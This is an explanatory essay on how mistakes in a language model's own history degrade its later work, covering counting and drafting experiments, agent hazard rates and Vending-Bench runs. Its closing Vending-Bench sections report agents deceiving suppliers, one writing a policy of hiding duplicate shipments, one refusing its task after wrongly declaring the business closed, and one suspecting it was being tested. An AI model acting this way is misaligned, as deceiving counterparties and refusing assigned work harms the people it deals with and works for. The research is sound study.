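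When nothing interfered, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps on either of the two machines that ran the test. The result differs from the running sum because adding one to the previous number is much easier than looking up a two-digit number and adding that.

Serval then falsified the count once in each run. At about step 100, it changed the model's own reply in the history to give a count ten higher than the true one, and the run continued to step 200. In all 20 runs the model carried on from the false number, and 16 to 20 steps later its count was still exactly ten too high. Each reply followed correctly from the last, so turn accuracy remained high even though every count was wrong when checked against the ledger.

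A second set of runs tested whether a correction could break this pattern. A program that knew the true count put a short reminder of the last valid number before every later message. All 20 runs returned to the right count, usually after one step and never after more than two, so the model could use correct information when it had it. Without the reminder, it continued from the number in its own last line, as its instructions had told it to.

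It is less clear how often the reminder has to appear. In a harder test, Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before every message, and the model lost count by itself in 15 of 20 runs. When the exact reminder also appeared before every message, the model never lost count. When neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder, the model lost count in 19 runs, so the added length did not explain the improvement.

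A single reminder, given just after the first counting error, had mixed results in the 15 runs with an error to correct. The count recovered and stayed right to the end in four runs, recovered but later went wrong again in four, was right only briefly in one, and was never right again in five. In the remaining run, the error came too late to judge. The sample is small, but the results suggest that one correction among many wrong lines may not be enough to get the count right and keep it right.

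In the 400-step runs with irrelevant text, roughly two thirds of the model's replies contained a wrong count, but the sums and codes in those replies were about as accurate as in undisturbed runs. This hints that wrong answers in the history don't make a model worse at everything. However, the estimates allow an increase in errors of up to about 60% on one machine, and Serval wasn't testing for self-conditioning here.

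I think the in-context-learning account can accommodate this. Most of the wrong counts were probably correct updates to a total that already contained a slip, so they were still examples of how to count. The histories in the running-sum experiment, however, contained updates that broke the rule. That would mean a steady error harms a model's later work less than a history of erratic errors does, even if the steady error does more damage to the final result.

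The ledger also shows that accuracy can decline without any earlier mistake. The model's errors in recognizing repeated codes rose from 0.19% of steps before step 200 to 1.1% afterward. The rate rose even when Serval counted only steps with no error of any kind in the history, although this left just five late errors on each machine. Later in the run, the model had more codes to remember, and some repeats were much further back.

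Both useful reminders depended on a program that already had the answer. A ledger program can easily keep its own count, but it would be harder to build one that can always determine which date a traveller needs. The falsified count and the reminders were tested on only one small model, Qwen3-8B, and Serval warns against extending the counter result to harder arithmetic.

### Newer models and other tasks

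Addition and counting are unusual in having one right answer at every step. An agent doing real work chooses among many actions, and it can depart from a plan and still succeed. Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for success on long real tasks, and that further training could change their results. They also read accounts of failed agent runs and judged that many looked similar to self-conditioning. Pakhomov and colleagues point out that the experiment also had no external environment. A wrong total existed only in the text, so correcting the text fully corrected the error, but an agent that has bought the wrong ticket can't undo the purchase by correcting its text.

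Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, used somewhat more lifelike bookkeeping tasks, including tracking budgets, warehouse stock and laboratory volumes. On each of 100 turns, a model was told of deliveries, transfers or corrections and answered a question about the current state. The accuracy of three models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. In runs where the questions never became harder, the models answered 10–14% correctly over turns 21 to 100. When a program replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state, they answered 82–86% correctly.

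This collapse is far larger than self-conditioning alone could explain. The summary shortened the context, removed the model's earlier answers and did the bookkeeping for it, and Şenol says the experiment can't separate these effects. The scoring differs too. Each answer had to match the true state, so a model that lost track of one delivery could lose marks on every later question involving it.

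Şenol had GPT-4o-mini answer each question several times and measured how similar its explanations were. As accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity rose from 0.94 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement between the answers fell only from 0.79 to 0.64, and mostly after the accuracy was already lost, so someone watching for erratic behaviour would have had little warning.

A smaller experiment by Şenol comes closer to isolating the effect of the model's own words. In 48 mathematics problems that a user revealed piece by piece, GPT-4o-mini solved 90% when it saw only the user's messages and 69% when it also saw its own earlier replies. Llama-4 Scout solved 96% without its replies and 85% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Including the replies also made the input longer, which may explain part of the gap.

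None of these were leading models by late 2026. A stronger one, Gemma 4 31B, did so well on the bookkeeping questions that Şenol couldn't make them hard enough to test it. That is encouraging, but a stronger model might still show the same weakness on problems that are hard for it.

Some newer models do lose accuracy when wrong answers appear under their own name. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a problem, a history in which the model had already answered it wrongly, and then the same problem again. Five such turns lowered accuracy on programming by an average of 36%, and planted wrong answers lowered it on spatial reasoning by 37%. In three smaller models, one earlier mistake lowered accuracy by 10–42% and five lowered it by 24–62%.

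This differs somewhat from what the running-sum experiment measured. Here the question never changed, so a model could fail just by repeating the answer in front of it, and the smaller models mostly failed this way. On a set of graduate-level science questions with ten wrong turns in the history, at least three quarters of their wrong answers were the planted one. The planted answers were random choices, so the models weren't just making mistakes they would have made anyway. Self-conditioning would require them to make different mistakes on different questions.

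Nam and colleagues also found that training small models by rewarding correct answers gave little protection on its own against mistakes in the history. When the training problems included wrong earlier answers, accuracy with a bad history was 43% higher than after the ordinary training. Even then, the models didn't reliably get better at correcting themselves over several attempts. These models had at most 4 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions. The results may not apply to large thinking models, because their reward training covers much longer work in which they encounter plenty of their own mistakes.

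Evidence from ordinary conversations is mixed. In *HalluHard*, a 2026 test of models including GPT-5, models made more false statements in later turns of tasks that required citations. *HalluHard* attributes the rise to self-conditioning because the same wrong citations kept recurring. But a repeated citation is an old error, and doesn't by itself show a greater tendency to make new ones. In programming conversations, the rate of false content fell in later turns, perhaps because the requests were narrower.

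For current agents, the closest evidence comes from long command-line tasks. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides such tasks into segments and measures what share of the runs that reach each segment pass it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed about 88% per segment and GLM-5.3-Flash about 74%. After six segments, 47% of Claude's runs and 16% of GLM's had passed every segment, close to what multiplying the rates would give. The per-segment rates cover only runs that had passed every earlier segment, so they can't show how a serious mistake affects the work that follows. To measure that in a current model, experimenters would have to insert mistakes into an agent's history partway through a task and compare it with an agent at the same point whose history is clean.

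## Failed drafts shown to reasoning models

The thinking models that ignored wrong totals in the running-sum task had only an easy step to do at each turn. Cheng and colleagues gave thinking models harder problems, such as competition mathematics, along with a failed attempt at the same problem. Most of the models did worse than they had without the failed attempt. The researchers use the term "contextual drag" for the way a failed attempt in the context biases a model's next attempt towards similar errors.

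### A wrong draft in the prompt

The experiment covered 11 models and eight tasks. Four were sets of competition mathematics problems, and the others were graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, reasoning about short programs, and a number puzzle. Three proprietary models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) attempted only the mathematics because of the cost.

For each task, the eight open models first attempted the problems with nothing else in the prompt. The researchers used the failed answers of the three best performers as drafts, since poor drafts from weak models might hurt performance for less interesting reasons. They kept only problems on which the three models had produced at least two right answers and at least two wrong ones. This left ten of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American school competition.

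Each model then answered every problem 16 times without a draft and 16 times with one or two wrong drafts. The model's instructions were to check the draft step by step, stop at the first fatal error, give a verdict and then write a correct solution, reusing any sound ideas. The drafts included the written solution but not the longer reasoning that preceded it.

Showing gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, one wrong draft lowered its score on AIME 2024 from 51.9% to 17.5%. GPT-5's score fell from 88.8% to 88.1%, or one answer in 160, but it lost about six points on two of the other three mathematics sets. The open models mostly lost 10–20 points on mathematics and often more on other tasks. On the number puzzle, Qwen3-32B fell from 78.5% to 43.4% with one wrong draft and to 25.5% with two.

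Extra attempts didn't make up the loss from seeing a wrong draft. At least one of five answers from gpt-oss-20B was right on 83% of the AIME problems without a draft, and on 40% with a wrong one.

The AIME 2024 drafts came from Qwen3-32B and two of Nvidia's Nemotron reasoning models, and none came from gpt-oss-20B. Many of the losses in this experiment therefore come from reading another model's mistakes, which isn't self-conditioning. The drafts also appeared in the user's prompt, and a false claim in a model's own voice may be harder to reject, as Chen and colleagues found.

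The instruction to check the draft explains part of the fall in gpt-oss-20B's score. When the researchers removed it, the model's score with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 41.3%, which cut the loss from 34 points to about ten. But on the general-knowledge questions, removing the instruction raised the score with a wrong draft only from 22.7% to 25.5%, compared with 58.9% with no draft. For Nemotron-32B on the science questions, removing the instruction lowered the score from 49.4% to 39.4%.

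### Copying the shape of a solution

The number puzzle let Cheng and colleagues measure what a model takes from a draft. In the Game of 24, a player must make 24 from four whole numbers, using each once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. An answer forms a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations at the joints. Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 8, and a wrong draft proposes (8 − 2) × (3 − 1), which makes 12:

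```
        ×
      /   \
     −     −
    / \   / \
   8   2 3   1
```

The tree edit distance between two answers is the smallest number of nodes that must be inserted, deleted or relabeled to turn one tree into the other. Changing the minus on the right to a plus gives (8 − 2) × (3 + 1) = 24, a correct answer at distance 1 from the draft. Another correct answer, (8 × 3) × (2 − 1), is at distance 3 because one operation and two numbers have to change.

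The researchers measured how far the models' answers were from the wrong draft and found that they were closer when the models had read it. This held even when the researchers removed the prompt's invitation to reuse sound ideas, so the models weren't just responding to that invitation.

An answer can be close to a wrong draft and still be correct, like the one at distance 1 above. The measurement therefore shows that models borrow a draft's structure, but not how much of the lost accuracy comes from this borrowing. It also compares only the final expressions, and a model may have tried many others before choosing one.

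### When the model knows the draft is wrong

A model might do badly only because it fails to notice that the draft is wrong. To test this, Cheng and colleagues reran the problems with a prompt that stated repeatedly that the draft's answer was incorrect and told the model not to copy it. They also picked out the original runs in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong.

The table gives accuracy on the ten AIME 2024 problems.

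| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Draft labelled wrong | Model judged the draft wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 28.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 25.0% | 53.6% |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.5% | 53.1% | 60.6% | 76.0% |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 76.9% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 48.8% | 49.0% |

Labelling the draft as wrong helped the Nemotron and Qwen models a little, made no difference to gpt-oss-20B and made gpt-oss-120B worse. The label helped more on the general-knowledge questions, where five of six models scored higher with a labelled wrong draft than with no draft. These questions are multiple choice, so knowing that one option is wrong makes them easier.

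The Nemotron models did better after judging the draft wrong for themselves than with no draft. This comparison makes every model look better, because it includes only the runs in which the error was easy enough to find. Even so, gpt-oss-20B got only 28.5% right after recognizing that the draft was wrong. On the Game of 24, the same model got 79.0% right after rejecting the draft, compared with 78.5% without one. Whether a model recovers after noticing an error seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

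### Repeated refinement and two remedies

Some systems try to improve an answer by having the model repeatedly revise its last attempt. When Cheng and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-20B, accuracy gradually fell, while majority voting among independent attempts steadily raised it. Unlike the votes in the running-sum experiment, these attempts didn't share a faulty history.

A rough calculation from the AIME 2024 scores shows how revision can make a model worse. With a correct draft in its prompt, gpt-oss-20B answered correctly 73.1% of the time, and with a wrong draft 17.5% of the time. If a share *a* of its current answers is right, the share after one more round is

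0.731*a* + 0.175(1 − *a*)

Starting from 51.9% accuracy, this calculation gives 46% after one revision, 43% after two, and eventually about 39%. In each revision, the model spoils more than a quarter of its correct answers and fixes fewer than a fifth of its wrong ones. The calculation treats all problems as equally hard and assumes that the model handles its own drafts as it handled those of other models, so the exact figures are unreliable.

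Among other remedies, Cheng and colleagues tried cleaning up the draft before the model used it. In one version, the model rewrote the draft and then solved the problem with the rewritten draft in its prompt. In another, it made a plan from the problem alone, filtered the draft to keep only the steps that seemed correct and fitted the plan, and worked from those. Nemotron-32B scored 66.8% on the science questions without a draft and 39.4% with a wrong draft and no instruction to check it. Rewriting the draft raised the score to 48.2%, and filtering raised it to 68.5%.

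Filtering worked less well on the general-knowledge questions, where it raised Qwen3-32B's score to only 39.1%, against 70.6% without a draft. In many cases it beat rewriting, probably because the model made its plan before the mistakes were in its context. Both methods at least double the computation. A developer who knows that the draft is wrong can more simply delete it and start again. Cleaning is useful when nobody knows whether the draft is wrong, because deleting every draft would also lose the correct ones, which help a great deal.

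The other remedy was to train gpt-oss-20B to start over when a draft was wrong. The researchers built 80,000 training examples. In half of them, the draft was wrong, and the model pointed out the error in its reasoning, then continued with a solution it had written without seeing any draft. In the other half, the model confirmed that the draft was correct and reused its answer. This training raised the AIME 2024 score with a wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6%, but scores on the other three mathematics sets rose by only 2–7 points.

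The training also made the model worse at using good drafts. Its scores with a correct draft fell by 22–28 points on all four sets. On AIME 2024, it scored 50.6% with a correct draft after training, about what it had scored without a draft before training. It seems to have learned, in part, to disregard drafts, whether right or wrong.

When the researchers instead rewarded gpt-oss-20B only for correct final answers, its scores when shown a wrong draft rose by just 2–5 points. Nam and colleagues got a similar result with smaller models.

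### Errors within one reasoning trace

A thinking model also rereads its reasoning trace, the text it writes before its answer, while writing it, and that trace may contain failed attempts. *FoE* (short for "Forest of Errors"; Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied how errors spread within these traces. A strong language model marked the errors in each trace, and another model scored, from 1 to 5, how likely each earlier error was to have caused a later one. An error without a likely cause counted as a root, and a root and the errors that stemmed from it formed a tree.

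Suppose a model misreads "at least three" as "exactly three". This is a root error, the wrong count that follows is its child, and a probability calculated from that count is its grandchild. When Jiang and colleagues corrected the root, new errors appeared much more slowly, even if it had already produced several, but when they corrected only a child or grandchild, the root kept producing new errors. Similarly, in the Lisbon booking, correcting a search for flights on the 13th would achieve little while the date from step 3 stayed wrong.

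Thinking models often solve a problem, then solve it again in another way. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B's first solutions contained an average of 6.9 trees with 7.1 errors per tree, and its later solutions contained 8.1 trees with 8.4 errors per tree. That is roughly 49 errors per first solution, but the model answered 61% of these problems correctly, so many of the marked errors must have been harmless or quickly corrected. The counts are therefore better for comparing solutions than for measuring how bad they are.

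On AIME 2025, Qwen3-32B's later solutions replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one more often than they corrected a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues excluded cases where both the first and later solutions were right. Of the remaining cases, 13.0% went from right to wrong, 7.1% went from wrong to right, and the rest were wrong both times.

Models also became worse at accepting corrections. The researchers interrupted Qwen3-8B with a message pointing out an error from early in its reasoning. During the first solution, it properly corrected the error 67.1% of the time. During later solutions, it refused 31.1% of the time and made a "fake correction" 64.2% of the time, changing the text but continuing with the old logic. Something similar may happen when gpt-oss-20B declares a draft wrong and then fails anyway. However, the context is longer and the error is further back during later solutions,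 so long-context degradation may explain some of the change.

Jiang and colleagues used these findings to develop a method for shortening reasoning. When the model is very uncertain about its next word, the method estimates what the model would write after "No, I made a mistake" and makes those continuations less likely. It also prompts the model for an interim answer at regular intervals and stops the reasoning once most of these answers agree. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.0% to 75.6%, while the model wrote about half as much. The gain is only five more correct answers in 90, but the result suggests that the omitted text was of little use.

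Thinking models can still be better than ordinary ones at recovering from a mistake. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared small open models of both kinds, using GPT-4o to look for failures in their reasoning. Among mathematics traces with at least one failure, the thinking models reached the right answer 40.8% of the time and the ordinary models 17.8%. On a logical reasoning test, the ordinary models did better, at 24.5% compared with 11.1% for the thinking models. All these rates overstate how often the models recovered, because the failures counted include lucky guesses, which are correct answers by definition.

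Thinking models expressed doubt three to seven times as often as ordinary ones, but answers that included such doubts were no more likely to be right. Self-correction, however, was associated with higher accuracy. When Qwen3-4B with thinking attempted the same mathematics problem several times, the attempts in which it corrected itself were right about 27 percentage points more often than the others.

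### Whether thinking protects a model

Sinha and colleagues reported that thinking "fixes" self-conditioning, while Cheng and colleagues found that thinking models suffer from contextual drag. Both groups tested Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, so the choice of model family doesn't explain the disagreement.

It may matter that the running-sum history held only totals, with no reasoning for a model to follow. The Game of 24 results show models borrowing from the reasoning in failed solutions. But bare answers can do harm too. In the spatial-reasoning test by Nam and colleagues, the planted mistake was just a number, chosen at random between 0 and 100 when a model always solved the problem correctly. Accuracy still fell in all three large models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose thinking before answering was limited to 2,048 tokens.

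Difficulty is another possible explanation. A thinking model can add up a list of numbers again with little risk of error, but it may fail to solve a competition problem a second time. If difficulty were the main reason, seeing wrong answers should hurt models least on the problems they find easy. Nam and colleagues tested this on science questions and found that a model's accuracy on its first try barely predicted its accuracy after it had seen wrong answers. They used small models without extended thinking, so their result is weak evidence about thinking models. The Game of 24 also casts doubt on this explanation, because Qwen3-32B lost 35 points there even though anyone can check an answer by doing the arithmetic.

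A more convincing difference is that Cheng and colleagues gave the model a failed draft of the problem it was solving and told it to examine that draft, whereas each turn of the running sum brought a new word to add. Thinking may therefore stop past mistakes from making a model careless about new questions, but still leave it vulnerable to a bad approach to the current one. Researchers could test this by giving the same thinking models failed drafts of unrelated problems.

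If that is right, how much protection an agent gets depends on the kind of task. An agent on its fifth attempt to repair the same program has four failed drafts in its history, much like the models in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. The situation of an agent that misread a baggage rule and has moved on to choosing a hotel is closer to the running-sum task.

Stronger models may also be less affected by failed drafts. Cheng and colleagues suggest that contextual drag reflects a basic limit of models built on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, because such models can't truly reset their reasoning. GPT-5's score on AIME 2024 fell only slightly, which makes such a hard limit less likely. But the failed drafts GPT-5 read came from weaker models, and their errors may have been easy for it to spot.

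If stronger models do make deeper errors, GPT-5 could find its own failures harder to escape. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, points out that in that case the problem could get worse as models improve. A fair test would show GPT-5 its own failed drafts.

How much a model thinks may matter as well as how strong it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost at most 7.5 points on any of the mathematics sets in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, but was among the models that did much worse in Nam and colleagues' tests, where its thinking had a tight limit. The tasks also differed, so the limit is only a possible cause.

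None of this helps when an agent reasons correctly from a wrong result. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, problems with handling earlier work accounted for 52% of GPT-5.4's errors and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's. In the largest group of these errors, the model did the current step correctly but started from a wrong result it had produced earlier.

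## Whether agents fail more as a real task goes on

Experiments with planted mistakes show that a faulty history can harm an agent's work, but not how much of the failure in ordinary tasks it explains. One way to investigate this is to measure the hazard rate, the chance that an agent fails at a given point in a task if it hasn't already failed. Failing here means losing the task, so an agent that hasn't failed may still have made smaller mistakes. If self-conditioning were the main cause of failure, those mistakes would accumulate in the history and the hazard rate would rise as the task went on.

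*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a formula for this. It assumes that every step is equally hard, that the chance of error at the first step is q, and that each earlier error adds c to the chance of another. The average chance of error at step t is then about q(1 + c)^(t − 1). With q = 0.01 and c = 0.02, it rises from 1% at the first step to 2.6% at step 50. The formula is a rough approximation that nobody has fitted to data, and the chance of error may not rise if some steps are harder than others.

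### A half-life for agents

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has the best-known data on long tasks. It assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and measured each task's length by how long people took to complete it. It then estimated the task length at which each agent succeeded half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the original study, this was 59 minutes. For an 80% success rate, it was 15 minutes.

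The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple model of these results in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In this model the hazard rate is constant, as in radioactive decay, so each agent has a half-life T and succeeds on a task of length t with probability

2^(−t/T)

An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. These figures follow from the constant-error formula, with task length measured in minutes of human work instead of steps. The formula would hold if a long task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task.

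The model predicts that the task length for 80% success is 0.32 of the half-life, which gives 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as a hint that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard predicts less than 1%. Ord suggested that people might be better than agents at repairing failed subtasks. He also noted that the human curve combined people of different ability, which would make it fall more slowly even if each person had a constant hazard.

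### The hazard rate falls with task length

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, for how the hazard changes. The probability of success becomes

2^(−(t/T)^k)

With k = 1 the hazard is constant, which is the half-life model. The hazard rises as a task goes on if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord accepted that the hazard declines and that the half-life model was probably wrong.

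The table shows what these values would mean for an agent or a person who succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks.

| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 16 hours | under 0.01% | 3% | 14% |

With k = 0.6, the hazard at four hours is 57% of the hazard at one hour. But the same curve predicts more failures on short tasks than a constant hazard does. The agent would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about 3 seconds, compared with 52 seconds under a constant hazard.

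Figures that far from the middle of the data are unreliable. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and its estimate of the task length for 99% success is 20 times as long. Ord finds the Weibull slightly more plausible before looking at the data, but concludes that nobody knows which curve is right. For long tasks, the choice matters less to the question of self-conditioning, because the hazard also eventually decreases with a log-logistic curve.

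Better models have mostly lowered the hazard at every length by the same factor, leaving k almost unchanged. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to be an exception because it did very well at the 50% threshold but only moderately at 80%, the pattern a value of k closer to that of humans would produce. But its estimated k was similar to that of other agents. Ord found this puzzling and thought it might be due to the small amount of data on any one model.

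### Long tasks and late steps

A falling hazard in METR's data doesn't rule out self-conditioning, because the data compare tasks of different lengths and don't show whether an agent becomes more error-prone in the last hour of a four-hour task. A four-hour task may also consist mostly of routine work, so its individual steps could be easier than those of a one-hour task.

Mixing easy and hard tasks can also, by itself, make the hazard seem to fall when it is constant within each kind of task. For example, a hypothetical agent with a half-life of 4 hours on easy tasks and 20 minutes on hard ones would succeed on 48% of one-hour tasks if half the tasks of every length were easy. If the hazard were constant for the whole collection, the agent would then succeed on 5% of four-hour tasks. It would actually succeed on 25%, because almost all of its successes at that length would be on easy tasks.

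The agent's failure rate could even be rising within each kind of task. With the same half-lives as before but k = 1.2, which makes the agent more likely to fail as it goes on, the overall figures are still 48% and 25%. METR's data are therefore compatible with a moderate amount of self-conditioning, though a very strong effect would be more likely to show up in them.

Repairs can also hide a rise in mistakes late in a task, because an agent that fixes its mistakes before the end still counts as successful. Agents have many chances to do this in software work, since a failed test can reveal an error they overlooked.

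To settle the question, researchers would need to know whether each step was wrong, whether the mistake was new or followed from an earlier one, and how hard the step would have been with an error-free history. They could then compare how often agents make new mistakes at equally hard steps, with and without earlier errors in the history.

### Mistakes counted step by step

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide part of this information in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They studied 2,518 runs by agents based on Claude, GPT, Gemini and several Chinese models, and had labels for each step in two kinds of work, which were repairing real software and completing tasks in a computer terminal. A step counted as wrong if it was a bad decision given the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from any route to a solution.

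After a correct step, the next one was wrong 3.0% of the time in software repairs and 5.3% in terminal tasks. After a wrong step, the next one was wrong 40.4% and 58.1% of the time. Much of this gap may have causes other than self-conditioning. An agent that has chosen a hopeless strategy will take several wrong steps to carry it out. Hard tasks also produce more wrong steps throughout, so wrong steps will tend to follow one another even if none affects another.

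The rates imply that a streak of wrong steps lasted about 1.7 steps on average in software repairs and 2.4 in terminal tasks. Self-conditioning should last longer, because the mistakes stay in the history even after the agent is taking correct steps again. A better test would use only steps that come right after a correct one, and check whether they go wrong more often when the history contains an earlier mistake.

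Rahman and colleagues also had language models judge whether each mistake was new or a consequence of an earlier one. New mistakes made up 58% of the total in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. Unless the total number of mistakes rose by about half or more, new mistakes became less frequent. The change in shares shows that old errors spread through the run, as the date did in the Lisbon booking, but not that agents became careless. Two judges agreed only moderately well on which mistakes were new.

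How often agents recovered from a mistake depended heavily on the environment. Software agents failed to notice their first mistake in 76% of cases, but they still solved the task 72% of the time after making one, because tests and error messages exposed the problem. Terminal agents usually noticed their mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. This supports the idea that success curves depend partly on repairs, and that agents can make mistakes at the same rate but fail at very different rates.

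Failed runs often go wrong early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failures of multi-agent systems. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, long before the failure became visible. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

An early median fits a falling hazard, but the measure is biased towards early faults because agents often keep trying after a mistake, which lengthens the run. A fault at step 10 is halfway through a 20-step run, but only an eighth of the way through if the agent continues to step 80. A single language model, Claude, also did all the annotation. In 37 of 88 runs, it placed the fault earlier than the step that people had marked as decisive. These labels don't necessarily conflict, because the people were looking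 for the step whose correction would have saved the run.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports that agents become more likely to make an error at each step as a run goes on. Nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, did simulated tasks such as keeping account balances, editing a string and following a chain of links with a tool. On long tasks, their accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. But Mittal describes errors as permanent once made, so a wrong balance probably makes later steps count as wrong even when the model handles them correctly. Sinha and colleagues designed turn accuracy to avoid this problem. The models were also old by the time of the study, and the tasks were artificial.

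When Mittal gave the models only recent history and a carried-over state, their success fell faster with task length than when they had the full history. If self-conditioning were the only factor, the shorter record should have improved results, as it did in the running-sum experiment, because it contains fewer old mistakes. The loss of useful information or errors in the carried-over state seem to have outweighed that benefit.

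### Failures that resemble self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning outside the running-sum task by reading another team's notes on failed agent runs. The runs came from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools; ALFWorld, a simulated household; and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They searched for cases in which an agent kept repeating earlier mistakes until the run failed. Relevant labels included plans made inefficient by earlier errors, and misjudged progress. They estimated that about 20% of the GAIA failures, 48% of the ALFWorld failures and 33% of the WebShop failures resembled self-conditioning.

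In one WebShop failure, the agent got stuck in a loop, rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. It may have repeated itself because its history was full of failed searches, or it may have had no better idea. Nobody reran the agent from the same point with a clean history, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

The percentages have other weaknesses. Sinha and colleagues were looking for signs of an effect they had already proposed, and they read only failed attempts, so they couldn't tell how often agents repeat mistakes and still succeed. Some of the cases may be repeats of old mistakes rather than new ones, and the researchers acknowledge that judging a step in these tasks is subjective.

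### A vending machine business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) followed agents through much longer runs. Each agent managed a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. It emailed suppliers, set prices, and directed a second agent that stocked the machine and collected the cash. A run could last 2,000 messages. The agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes and look them up later.

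The better models handled all of this easily in their good runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 in cash and goods over its five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But it sold nothing in its worst run, and every model had runs that collapsed.

The collapses usually began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent assumed that the goods had arrived by that morning. The goods often came later in the day, so the agent's order to stock the machine failed. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agent typically looked for a more serious cause.

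In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent concluded that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the $2 fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime, and later refused to continue because the business no longer existed. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly believed that a supplier had kept its money, and sent demands whose deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second. Each message made some sense as a continuation of the previous ones. It looks as if the agent's earlier messages led to the later ones, but the agent also still held its original false belief, which might have been enough to keep it making mistakes.

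The record could also lead an agent to resume its task. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245. More than 800 messages later, it reread an old delivery email and noticed that the supplier had sent the email after the failed attempt to stock the machine. It tried again and made some sales.

Backlund and Petersson considered whether the agents collapsed because their contexts had filled up. Across nine models, the average day the context filled had almost no correlation (0.167) with the average day sales stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context was full. Filling the context therefore probably did not trigger the collapses. Worse performance with a long context could still have contributed, because the context stayed at 30,000 tokens once full, and a constant extra risk of error could cause a collapse on any later day.

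In a test of memory size, GPT-4o mini did best with 10,000 tokens of history and worse with 60,000 than with 30,000. Long-context degradation could explain this, because a longer history is harder to use. Self-conditioning could too, because a longer history keeps old mistakes in context for longer. The test had only five runs for each size, with large differences between runs, so it isn't strong evidence for either explanation.

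### Current models on the same task

The collapses have largely disappeared among the best models. *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' newer edition of its benchmark, simulates a full year and typically takes 3,000–6,000 messages. It adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs reports that the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse. The new edition's clearer instructions and better tools for notes and reminders may explain some of the improvement.

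GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026, finishing the test's year with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn much more, about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's summary of the test, *Vending-Bench 2*.

In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the main remaining concern is that agents deceive their suppliers, and losing track of the task is less of a problem. Models still constantly misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true one was in the context or the agent's reasoning shows that it made the number up. In its own notes, Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, which could guide its later decisions.

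新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th. Throughout the year, the model suspected that it was being tested, and it took a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints to be part of the test. It was partly right, since the simulation does include such events. But it placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale prices that would have raised its profits.

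## Agents that copy their earlier actions and drift from a goal

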